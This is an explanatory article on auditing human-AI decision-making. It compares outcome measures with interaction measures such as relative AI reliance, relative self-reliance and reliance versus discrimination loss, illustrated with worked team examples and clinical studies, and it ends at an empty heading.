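# Auditing human-AI collaboration: measuring the interaction as well as the final decision

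## Why a correct final decision can hide a faulty process

In human-AI decision-making, an artificial intelligence (AI) system gives advice and a person makes the decision. For example, a radiologist reads a scan alongside the software's suggested diagnosis, a loan officer sees a predicted chance of default next to an application, or a patient describes symptoms to a chatbot before deciding whether to call a doctor. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a survey of experiments, found that the most common measure of performance was accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct. But as long as the advice is good, a radiologist who accepts it without checking scores as well as one who weighs it against the scan.

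An audit of human-AI collaboration is an empirical study of a person and an AI system working on cases together. Auditors record both the interaction and the final decision, and look for faults in each. Earlier definitions of auditing were narrower. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits, quotes one that centres on the "collection and analysis of outcomes from a fixed algorithm or defined model", but adopts a broader definition under which human judgement can be part of the system. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), a fairness audit of a public employment agency, applies the broader view to operational data and measures how much an evaluation of the model alone would miss.

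### The steps an audit can observe

Take a radiologist who has to say whether a knee scan shows a lesion. An auditor could in principle observe seven steps:

1. The case: the scan and the patient's history, and also whatever part of them the AI received, which may be less.
2. The initial judgement, meaning the answer the radiologist gives before seeing any advice.
3. The request. Sometimes the software offers advice unasked. With a chatbot, the request includes everything the person chose to mention or leave out.
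4. The advice and its presentation: the recommendation, any confidence figure or explanation, and the moment it appeared.
5. Checking, such as opening an earlier scan or looking up a source.
6. Acceptance or override. An override is a final decision that departs from the AI's recommendation.
7. The result: the decision and, once somebody knows it, whether it was right.

An interaction trace is a time-stamped record of these steps. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a fairly full one for accountants. It would contain the accountant's independent estimate, the model's output with its sources and stated uncertainty, and a signed conclusion. Before signing, the accountant would rate agreement with the model from 1 to 7, list evidence that only one of them used, and explain where their reasoning diverges. Such a log does not prove that its contents are truthful, as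 the paper acknowledges. For example, an accountant in a hurry can read the model's answer first and then write a plausible "independent" estimate.

Interfaces order the steps of a decision differently, and the order determines which steps leave a record. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (Gomez, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 105 articles and coded 131 sequences of interaction, some of which combined several patterns. In the most common pattern, called AI-first (67 sequences), the case and the AI's answer appear together. In 28 sequences the person answered before seeing the AI's advice, and in 25 the person had to ask for help. In 16, the AI offered related information, such as a risk category, instead of an answer. More active exchanges were rare. People could adjust the AI's inputs or outputs in nine sequences, one party could hand the decision to the other in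 nine, and the AI led a dialogue in six. The review covers studies up to June 2023, before coding agents came into wide use.

The AI-first pattern leaves no initial judgement to compare with the final one, which, as Gomez and colleagues point out, makes the AI's influence hard to measure. Asking people to answer first provides that judgement but may change their behaviour. In one experiment described in the review, participants who had committed to a provisional diagnosis rarely revised it when the AI disagreed.

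### Trust, reliance and two kinds of measure

Trust is an attitude towards a system, and reliance is the behaviour of acting on its advice. The two often don't match. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) notes that a person may distrust a system and still have to use it, and Lai and colleagues list workload, time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence as other influences on reliance. More trust doesn't reliably lead to better decisions either. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment in which conversational explanations raised people's trust but also made them follow the AI too readily. A trust questionnaire is therefore a poor substitute for a record of what people did.

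Over-reliance means accepting AI advice that the person should have rejected, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that the person should have accepted. Appropriate reliance roughly means following the AI when and only when it is the better guide, but researchers disagree on the exact definition. Raees and Papangelis found three different views of it in only 22 studies. The competing formulas come from experiments that record people's judgement before and after they receive the advice.

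An outcome measure describes the final result, such as the share of correct decisions or the time they took. An interaction measure describes what happened between the person and the AI before that, such as how often the person accepted wrong advice. The simplest interaction measure, the rate of agreement with the AI, is also one of the least informative, because people can agree for good or bad reasons.

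### Two teams with the same score

Suppose a person and an AI each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions alone. The person gets 70 right and the AI gets 80. Two teams then answer the questions, each pairing the same AI with a person who gets 70 right alone. Team A always follows the AI. In Team B, the person sometimes overrules the AI when they disagree.

| Who was right before the advice | Cases | Team A right | Team B right |
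|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| Only the person | 12 | 0 | 8 |
| Only the AI | 22 | 22 | 14 |
| Neither | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 80 |

When the person and the AI are both wrong on a yes-or-no question, they give the same answer, so nothing in the last 8 cases prompts anyone to think again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also points out that when the person's first answer matches the advice, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or simply held the same view. That leaves 34 disagreements, in which the advice was wrong 12 times and right 22 times. Team A accepted the advice every time. Team B accepted wrong advice in 4 cases and rejected right advice in 8.

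Both teams score 80, but in Team A, removing the person would not change any decision. Even these counts do not show why, because someone who studied every case and decided to defer to the AI would produce the same figures as someone who clicked "accept" without reading. Only a record of the checking step could distinguish the two.

If an update makes the AI fail on 15 of the 58 cases that it and the person both used to get right, Team A drops 15 points to 65, below the 70 that the person would score alone. If the person in Team B continues to correct the AI in two-thirds of the cases where only the person is right, Team B drops 5 points, to 43 + 18 + 14 = 75.

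The protection is weaker if the new errors fall where the person is also weak. If the AI fails on 11 of the 22 cases that only it had solved, Team A drops to 69 and Team B to 73. The order reverses if the AI improves. If it learns to solve the 12 cases that only the person had solved, Team A reaches 92 and Team B only 84. Always following the AI can therefore produce better results, but it makes them depend entirely on the next version of the software.

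Clinical data include a similar case. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, collected seven studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. In two of the studies, both in endoscopy, final accuracy was 80%. One used a simulated AI on possible inflammatory lesions of the small bowel, and the other used a real tool on video clips of colorectal lesions.

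| | Small bowel | Colorectal |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 78% | 77% |
| AI alone | 81% | 73% |
| Final decision | 80% | 80% |
| Took the AI's side when only it was right | 184 of 534 (34%) | 827 of 1,078 (77%) |
| Kept their own answer when only they were right | 336 of 397 (85%) | 954 of 1,494 (64%) |

The small-bowel clinicians rejected good advice (350 cases) far more often than they accepted bad advice (61). Clinicians in the colorectal study more often accepted bad advice (540 cases) than rejected good advice (251). A designer would want to fix different things in the two systems, but couldn't tell that from their identical final scores. The tasks and the AI systems also differed, so the comparison does not show why the clinicians behaved as they did.

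### How often the pair beats its better member

Complementarity means that the human-AI team does better than either the person or the AI alone. It is a property of results, whereas reliance is a behaviour. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) adds that complementarity requires an exchange of information, which may produce an answer that neither side began with.

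Neither Team A nor Team B achieves complementarity, since the AI alone also scores 80. Campagner and colleagues prove that complementarity requires two things, provided that the person never abandons an answer that both share. The team beats the AI only if the person's overrides correct it more often than they replace a right answer with a wrong one, and it beats the person only if switching to the AI's answer helps more often than it hurts. Team B's switches helped 14 times and hurt 4 times, so it scores 10 points above the person alone. Its overrides helped 8 times and hurt 8 times, so it only matches the AI. Of the seven clinical studies, three showed complementarity. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and their overrides did more harm than good.

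The reference point for the wider literature has been *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that statistically pools 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports each comparison as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by their spread. On average, teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The second result varied with which was better alone. Where people outperformed the AI, the team did better than both (g = 0.46), and where the AI outperformed people, the team did worse than the AI (g = −0.54).

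Vaccaro and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that used one interface for several tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds. On the reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was 4 points below the AI alone. On the birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's advice. This hypothesis is about the interaction and can't be tested with average scores, so they ask researchers to deposit interaction logs in a shared repository.

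Most of the systems in those experiments predate generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same team, uses a pipeline of AI agents to find and code new studies, and reports on 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers about generative AI. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (by 0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 comparisons, because few experimenters had measured the AI by itself. Results were better where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, although the paper presents this finding as exploratory. The team checked the pipeline on 30 papers at each stage.

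*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) offers a different reading of the 2024 result. Of the 74 papers behind that result, only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the right answers as they went along. When people saw the AI's explanations without this feedback, teams did worse than their better member (−0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (0.30), though its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies varied feedback on purpose, so this is a correlation. Still, the poor average may come partly from experiments that gave people no way to find out when the AI fails.

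### The case for judging by results

One can reasonably object that results are what matter to the people affected. If a doctor correctly diagnoses a fracture by accepting the software's finding without checking it, the patient is no worse off, and a well-documented consultation doesn't help a patient whose fracture the doctor missed. On this view, an interaction measure is useful only if it predicts or explains results.

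The two-team example partly supports the objection. Suppose a trainer urges the person in Team B to stand firm, and the person now keeps a right answer in 10 of the 12 cases but sides with the AI in only 10 of the 22. Over-reliance falls from 4 cases to 2, but the score also drops, from 80 to 78. *Alignment-Process-Outcome* (Li, Zhu and Narechania, 2026), a conceptual paper without data, similarly warns that people who look only at the process may penalise useful backtracking as waste. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* acknowledges that changes between first and final answers have no known value "without an independent quality criterion". Auditors cannot label an acceptance as over-reliance until they know the right answer, unless they planted the error themselves.

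These are good reasons not to use interaction measures alone, but they do not make the final score sufficient. Li and colleagues also observe that a good outcome can conceal collaboration in name only, and Team A fits that description. The interaction counts also meet the standard set by the objection. Both teams scored 80, so their scores could not show that the same bad update would take one team to 65 and the other to 75. The 12 cases in which only the person was right did show this, assuming that people go on treating a worse AI as they treated the better one, which only experiments can test.

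## Experiments that record the judgement before and after the advice

The figures for Team A and Team B depend on knowing what each person would have answered alone. Experimenters get this information from a two-step experiment, in which a participant studies a case and answers, sees the AI's advice, and then keeps or changes the answer. The design comes from psychologists who studied advice between people in the 1990s. They called it the judge-advisor system, because the "judge" makes the decision and the "advisor" only recommends.

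*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a typical trial. Participants read a person's profile, made a yes-or-no prediction about them and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation. To show that they had read the explanation, they had to pick out the features the AI had highlighted. Finally, they predicted again and gave a new confidence rating.

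### Eight outcomes and three ways to label them

The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight possible outcomes. Raees and Papangelis set out how the three views of appropriate reliance label them:

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
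| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
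| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

Under the traditional view, only the advice and the final answer matter, so a doctor who misses a fracture that the AI also missed counts as having over-relied on the AI, even if the doctor would have missed it alone.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, introduced the appropriateness view to separate people whom the AI misled from people who would have made the same mistake anyway. They keep only the four rows in which the person and the AI initially disagreed. If the two agreed and the person kept that answer, we can't tell whom the person relied on. If the person changed it, they followed neither the AI nor their own first judgement.

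The dominance view comes from Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023). *AI Shall Have No Dominion* defines dominance as the influence that an AI system can exert on human judgement, and divides it into a harmful part, automation bias, and a helpful part, algorithm appreciation. It labels each of the eight rows "beneficial" if the final answer is right and "detrimental" if it is wrong. "Over-reliance" here means giving up one's own answer for the AI's, whether or not that helps, so "beneficial over-reliance" is the same event that Schemmer and colleagues call correct AI reliance.

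The table works best for yes-or-no questions, where two wrong answers are always the same. With three possible diagnoses, a doctor and an AI can each choose a different wrong one. If the doctor then switches to the AI's diagnosis, the case falls in the first row, which the appropriateness view leaves out even though the doctor followed the AI.

The choice of view can change the result a great deal. The AI's advice was wrong in 20 of Team B's 100 cases, and the team ended up with the AI's wrong answer in 12 of them, so its traditional over-reliance rate is 12/20, or 60%. But in 8 of those 12 cases the person had already given the same wrong answer. The appropriateness view counts only the 12 cases in which the person first disagreed with the wrong advice, and the team switched to the AI's answer in 4 of these, which gives a rate of 33%. Raees and Papangelis give another formula in their appendix,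 which divides by all 34 initial disagreements and gives 4/34, or 12%. Under-reliance also varies, from 10% (8 of the 80 cases with right advice) to 36% (8 of the 22 cases in which only the AI was right). A reported rate of over-reliance is therefore hard to interpret without its formula.

### Measures of switching and of appropriate reliance

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, collect the formulas in common use. Applied to the two teams, which both scored 80, five of them give these results:

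| Measure | Formula | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the advice ÷ all cases | 100/100 (100%) | 84/100 (84%) |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 34/34 (100%) | 18/34 (53%) |
| Accuracy with initial disagreement | Right final answers after a disagreement ÷ initial disagreements | 22/34 (65%) | 22/34 (65%) |
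| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Switches to right advice ÷ cases where only the AI was right at first | 22/22 (100%) | 14/22 (64%) |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Right first answers kept ÷ cases where only the person was right at first | 0/12 (0%) | 8/12 (67%) |

The agreement fraction doesn't use the first answer. The switch fraction does, but it counts good and bad switches alike. Accuracy with initial disagreement can't distinguish the teams either, because Team B's better overrides exactly offset the good advice it refused. RAIR and RSR, which Schemmer and colleagues defined as a pair, distinguish them.

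For numerical answers, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| ÷ |advice − first answer|

If a valuer prices a house at £400,000, sees an AI estimate of £500,000 and settles on £450,000, the weight is 0.5. The measure does not show whether the change brought the price closer to the truth. Because it uses absolute distances, a valuer who moved away from the advice, to £350,000, would also score 0.5. On a yes-or-no question where the person and the AI first disagree, the weight is 1 for a switch and 0 otherwise, so it gives no more information than the switch fraction.

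RAIR and RSR do not determine the team's score by themselves, since the score also depends on how many cases of each kind there are. Schemmer and colleagues use the two rates to write out the condition for beating the AI, that overrides help more often than they hurt:

RSR × (cases where only the person was right) > (1 − RAIR) × (cases where only the AI was right)

For Team B, both sides equal 8. Suppose the two counts were swapped, so that only the person was right in 22 cases and only the AI was right in 12. With the same RAIR and RSR, the left side would be about 15 and the right side about 4, and the team would beat the AI by roughly 10 points.

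### Switching more often and choosing better

A high RSR may mean that people recognise wrong advice or that they are reluctant to change their minds. Comparing RAIR with 1 − RSR, the rate at which people give up a right answer for wrong advice, separates the two. Team B switched in 64% of the cases where switching helped and in 33% of those where it hurt. Team A switched in all cases of both kinds. Someone who tossed a coin at every disagreement would switch in about half of each.

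Schemmer and colleagues tested the effect of explanations on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. After two practice reviews with feedback, each person judged 16 reviews, first alone and then with the AI's advice. One group saw only the AI's verdict, while the other also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the verdict most. The AI was 86% accurate on the full data set, but the experimenters chose the 16 reviews so that it was wrong on half of them.

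| | Advice only | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Switched to wrong advice (1 − RSR) | 28.1% | 30.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Participants without explanations switched to right advice 29.6% of the time and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, so they barely distinguished between the two. They mostly kept their first answers, on a task where they did little better than chance. Schemmer and colleagues took the RSR of 72% as a sign that these participants could largely tell when the advice was wrong, but these results count against that interpretation.

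With explanations, the gap between good and bad switches grew from about 1 point to about 8. The rise in RAIR was at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05), and the small fall in RSR could easily be chance (p = 0.54). The explanations seem to have helped somewhat, but participants still did not do significantly better with the AI than alone.

In other experiments, explanations mainly made people more willing to switch. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people accepted more good advice when explanations included examples than when they only pointed to features of the case (RAIR was higher by 0.3% to 32.9%, a 99% confidence interval). But people also gave up more right answers with examples than with no explanation (RSR was lower by 1.0% to 24.6%, a 95% interval). The intervals are too wide to tell which effect was larger.

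A single combined score can hide this trade-off. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 points with one form of advice and by 3.8 points with another. Yet when the advice was wrong, participants correctly overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against taking the overall gain as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong. If people follow all advice a little more often, and most of it is right, a combined score will rise even if their judgement doesn't improve.

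### High agreement with little influence

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues extended the dominance view with further measures and applied them to four medical studies. Two of these show how little one can learn from the agreement fraction. In one, 12 radiologists looked for knee lesions in 120 magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans with advice from a simulated AI. In the other, seven orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures in 12 X-rays with advice from a real model. The final answers matched the AI's in 71% of the MRI cases and 72% of the X-ray cases.

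But the radiologists had switched to the AI's answer in only 3% of cases, and the orthopaedists in 19%. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues also compute an influence index, the rise in agreement with the AI between the first and final answers, corrected for chance agreement. It was zero for the MRI study and 0.27 for the X-ray study. The advice roughly doubled the orthopaedists' odds of being right and raised the radiologists' by only 6%. The X-ray study covers just 84 decisions, so its exact figures are uncertain. But an auditor who looked only at agreement would have judged the two systems equally influential.

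### What researchers measure, and on whom

In 2021, Lai and colleagues described the methods for studying human-AI interaction as still at an early stage and called for common frameworks. The 2026 review by Raees and Papangelis found that researchers had still not settled on one. From 729 search results, it selected 22 studies with an objective measure of appropriate reliance. Ten used the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. The number of studies that used each measure was:

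| Measure | Studies (of 22) |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| RAIR | 10 |
| RSR | 9 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
| Agreement fraction | 8 |
| Switch fraction | 8 |
| Accuracy with initial disagreement | 5 |
| Weight of advice | 1 |

More studies measured over-reliance than under-reliance, which Raees and Papangelis consider an imbalance. A design that makes people reject more advice, both correct and wrong, will look good in a study that counts only the wrong advice they accepted.

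Twenty of the 22 studies in the review used a procedure with two or more steps, but this does not make it the usual practice in the field. The review excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching. In the wider literature that Gomez and colleagues covered, people usually did not answer before seeing the advice.

The participants are a more serious limitation. In 20 of the 22 studies they were novices, mostly crowd workers who do small online tasks for pay. The formulas work equally well for experts, but we can learn little about radiologists from a rate measured on crowd workers who judge hotel reviews. In seven of the studies, the experimenters simulated the AI. Most of the tasks also had a fixed right answer, which RAIR and RSR require. Raees and Papangelis point out that the output of generative AI often has no such answer.

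### How a first answer affects the final one

Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that asking for a first answer may change people's behaviour in two ways. People who have already thought about a case may be harder to mislead, which is why some designers require a first answer as a form of cognitive forcing, an interface rule that makes people think before they can use the advice. People may also become attached to their first answer and ignore good advice, which Schemmer and colleagues suspect partly explains the low RAIR in their own experiment.

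*Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) used simulated AI systems to compare two orders, one showing the advice alongside the case and the other showing it after a first answer. Fourteen radiologists read 240 knee scans, half in each order. In a second study, 44 medical professionals read 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs), and the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two orders.

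| Accuracy | Knee MRI | ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 76% | 54% |
| AI alone | 80% | 70% |
| Clinicians answered first, then saw the advice | 77% | 66% |
| Advice appeared with the case | 84% | 82% |

Clinicians who answered first did worse in both studies, by 7 points on the scans and 16 on the ECGs. On the scans, they ended up only 1 point above their unaided accuracy, which suggests that they hardly used the advice. The size of the effect is less certain, because the two sets of scans may have differed in difficulty and there were only 20 ECGs. Even so, asking clinicians for a first answer clearly affects their final one.

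Schemmer and colleagues reply that the two-step figures approximate real behaviour. That is fair for comparisons within an experiment. If everyone answers first and only some people see explanations, a difference between the groups is still evidence about the effect of explanations. The absolute rates are much harder to transfer. A RAIR of 30% in a two-step experiment does not mean that users who see the advice immediately would reject 70% of the good advice they need. To estimate the distortion, auditors can randomly assign users to one order or the other, as Cabitza and colleagues did in the ECG study.

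### Systems that never record a first answer

Schemmer and colleagues suggest estimating the first answer when a deployed system doesn't record it. Researchers would collect unaided answers to similar cases, train a model on them to predict what a person would have said, and use its predictions in place of the missing answers. They describe this, too, as an approximation. The model may correctly predict how often people err on a type of case but be wrong about what a particular doctor thought of a particular scan.

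*Five Degrees of Separation* recommends a two-step pilot study in the same workplace, which costs two human judgements per case but only for a limited period. The pilot supplies three numbers: the accuracy of people alone (H), the accuracy of the AI alone (A) and the level of appropriate reliance (R). The paper then predicts accuracy under several ways of working. For people who answer first, the formula is:

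accuracy = H × A + [H × (1 − A) + (1 − H) × A] × R

The first term is the share of cases where both are right, assuming their errors are independent. The bracket is the share where only one of them is right, and R is meant to be the fraction of these cases that the person resolves correctly.

The paper reports errors of less than 5 points for the best-performing way of working in each of its four studies. The formula above is less accurate on the same data. It gives 77% for an X-ray study in which clinicians reached 88%, and 78% for the ECG study, in which they reached 66%. One likely reason is that the paper defines R over all cases, including those where the person and the AI agreed, but the formula applies it only to disagreements. A pilot can still show how often people accept good and bad advice, but auditors should report those counts directly and be cautious about predictions based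 on them.

### Cases in which the person and the AI agree

RAIR and RSR leave out every case in which the first answer matches the advice. For the two teams, that excludes 66 cases out of 100, including the 8 in which both the first answer and the advice are wrong and nothing prompts anyone to recheck. Researchers who use the measures accept this omission. For example, *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) measures appropriate reliance only when the first answer and the advice disagree.

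Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues try to recover these cases by recording confidence before and after the advice. They count a case as appropriate reliance if the person and the advice were both right and the person became more confident, or if both were wrong and the person became less confident. This detects an influence that the answers alone cannot show, but it has odd consequences. A radiologist who is right and fully confident both before and after the advice is not counted as relying appropriately. In the MRI study, appropriate reliance was only 28%, although the radiologists were right 79% of the time before they saw any advice. And a doctor who becomes less sure of a wrong diagnosis is counted as relying appropriately, even though the patient receives the same diagnosis. It seems safer to report the agreed cases separately, as counts of shared right answers and shared errors, with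 any changes in confidence alongside.

Leaving out agreements also makes the samples small. Team B's RSR of 67% is based on 12 cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 86%. Experimenters can get more disagreements by choosing cases that the AI gets wrong, as Schemmer and colleagues did. But participants then see far more errors than they would in normal use, and may trust the advice less.

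Schemmer and colleagues regard a RAIR and RSR of 100% as a theoretical goal, because some AI errors follow no pattern a person could detect. Team B rejected correct advice in 8 of the 22 cases where the team needed it. That is a poor result if the scans clearly supported the AI's answer, but it may be the best possible one if they did not. Partly for this reason, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes that researchers have the person's own prediction. With that prediction and the AI's advice, they can calculate the best result anyone could have reached by combining the two.

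## Comparing people with an ideal user of the same advice

Rejecting advice that later proves correct is not always a mistake. Suppose an AI is right in only 4 of the 14 blurred scans on which it disagrees with a radiologist. Overruling it on those scans is a sensible policy, even though it means rejecting correct advice 4 times. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman therefore object to calling reliance appropriate only when the advice turns out to be right. They compare people with an ideal user who sees the same case, the same first judgement and the same advice, knows how often the judgement and the advice are each right in cases of that kind, and picks whichever is more likely to be right.

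Hindsight can also lead to contradictory diagnoses. Imagine a Team C with the same AI and the same unaided answers as Teams A and B. It overrules the AI in 8 of the 34 disagreements, rightly in 3 and wrongly in 5. It scores 78, better than the person alone (70) but worse than the AI alone (80), which suggests that it followed the AI too little. Yet in 17 of its 22 errors it accepted wrong advice, which the hindsight definition counts as over-reliance. The four researchers point to the same contradiction in published experiments. They add that hindsight labels give the same weight to choosing the wrong answer when the person and the AI were almost equally likely to be right as to ignoring an AI that was far more likely to be right.

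### Reliance loss and discrimination loss

The framework starts from the reliance level, the share of initial disagreements in which the final decision follows the AI (on yes-or-no questions, the switch fraction). Four scores then show how well a team used the advice:

- The rational baseline (R₀) is the better of two fixed policies, always following the person or always following the AI.
- The rational benchmark (R) is the expected score of the ideal user, who chooses between the two case by case.
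- The constrained benchmark (Rᵐ) is the best score an ideal user could reach at the team's own reliance level. This user ranks the disagreements by the AI's expected advantage over the person, then follows the AI from the top of the list until the quota runs out.
- The team's actual score is B.

The gap R − R₀ is the most that choosing case by case can add. The framework expresses both kinds of loss as shares of it:

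reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) ÷ (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) ÷ (R − R₀)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, while discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. A team over-relies if its reliance level is above the ideal user's and under-relies if it is below, regardless of the outcome of any single case.

To apply this to Teams A and B, suppose that their questions concern scans and that image quality divides the 34 disagreements into two recognisable groups:

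| Disagreements | Cases | AI right | Person right | Ideal user follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp scans | 20 | 18 | 2 | The AI |
| Blurred scans | 14 | 4 | 10 | The person |

The ideal user gets 18 + 10 = 28 disagreements right. Adding the 58 cases that the person and the AI both get right brings the benchmark to 86. The baseline is 80, the score of the AI alone. Even the ideal user rejects right advice four times and accepts wrong advice twice, for a RAIR of 82% and an RSR of 83%. Team B has a RAIR of 64% and an RSR of 67%, and the ideal user's rates are more realistic targets for it than 100%.

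Team B follows the AI in 18 disagreements. An ideal user also limited to following the AI 18 times would do so only on sharp scans and expect 18 × 0.9 = 16.2 right answers. The person's answers would be right an average of 0.2 times on the 2 remaining sharp scans and 10 times on the blurred scans. The constrained benchmark is therefore 58 + 16.2 + 0.2 + 10 = 84.4.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
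| Actual score | 80 | 80 |
| Reliance level (ideal: 20/34, or 59%) | 34/34 (100%) | 18/34 (53%) |
| Constrained benchmark | 80 | 84.4 |
| Rational benchmark | 86 | 86 |
| Reliance loss | 6 points (100%) | 1.6 points (27%) |
| Discrimination loss | 0 points (0%) | 4.4 points (73%) |

Team B already follows the AI about as often as it should. For example, its counts are consistent with a person who followed the AI on 14 of the sharp scans and 4 of the blurred ones. Urging this person to trust the AI more could gain at most 1.6 points, whereas showing them that the AI is less reliable on blurred images could gain most of the rest. The same information would not help Team A as long as the person never considers overriding the AI. That person first needs a reason to form their own judgement, such as having to answer before seeing the advice.

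Team A has zero discrimination loss because it follows every recommendation and so never has to choose which ones to follow. The measure therefore can't show whether it would choose well. If Team A cut its reliance to the ideal 59% by overruling the AI at random, its score would fall to about 76, and the whole shortfall would be discrimination loss. Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman acknowledge that a remedy for one loss will probably affect the other.

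The benchmark also depends on which differences between cases the auditor thinks an ideal user could recognise. Without the information on image quality, the best policy is always to follow the AI, and the benchmark drops to 80. If the auditor treats every scan as a separate category, the ideal user in effect knows the answers and scores 92. This is a practical problem because in most experiments no two cases are identical. The framework therefore gives an upper estimate, which treats each case as unique, and a lower estimate, which groups similar cases and checks on held-out data that the groups are not too fine.

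### Three published experiments under the new measures

The researchers reanalysed three experiments using the upper estimate, then confirmed their conclusions with the lower one. In the first experiment, Lai and Tan (2019) had asked people to spot fake hotel reviews and found that people did better as the AI gave them more information. The reanalysis showed that nearly every group still scored below the rational baseline, and that the benchmark was only slightly above it. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user would have gained little from consulting them, so no explanation could have produced much complementarity. The comparison also helped explain why telling people the AI's accuracy worked better than highlighting words. Reliance loss was similar in the two groups, but people who knew the accuracy were better at choosing when to follow the AI.

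Bansal and colleagues (2021) had avoided such a mismatch by using an AI about as accurate as their participants. On questions from a law school admission test, the teams did better than either the person or the AI alone, but explanations did not significantly improve their performance. The researchers suspected that explanations made people rely too much on the AI. In the reanalysis, people did follow the AI more often than the ideal user would have, but this accounted for very little of their loss. Most of it came from following the AI on the wrong questions. The finding of complementarity had also obscured how little of the possible gain the teams achieved.

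In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues (2021), participants predicted whether a defendant would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction with the case, and others answered before seeing it. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. In the reanalysis, people who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought them closer to the right amount of reliance without helping them tell good advice from bad.

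### Measuring information that nobody used

The ideal user in this framework can only choose between the person's answer and the AI's. That works for a yes-or-no question but not for estimating a house price, where the best estimate may lie between the two. It also means that the 8 cases in which the person and the AI are both wrong never count as a loss, even if the scan contained enough information to reveal the error.

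*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed this restriction. It estimates how well an ideal user could decide from a person's decisions alone, and then from those decisions plus another piece of information, such as the AI's prediction. The difference is the value the person left unused. In data on 5,524 people who judged whether videos were deepfakes, the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the available information, and people's unaided judgements about 15%. The decisions people made after seeing the AI's predictions contained only about 30%, less than half of what the predictions alone contained.

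Guo and colleagues also tested whether the measure could guide design. They asked 421 people to estimate house prices before and after seeing an AI's estimate. The two AIs they compared were about equally accurate, but the one that used features disguised from the participants reduced people's errors slightly more (by 6.2 percentage points, against 6.0). Errors fell by 6.9 points when the display highlighted the features that gave people new information, compared with 5.9 points for a standard explanation. Because the researchers built the useful information into the task, the result shows that the method can work, but not how often real systems have such information to highlight.

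### Radiologists with and without an AI's predictions

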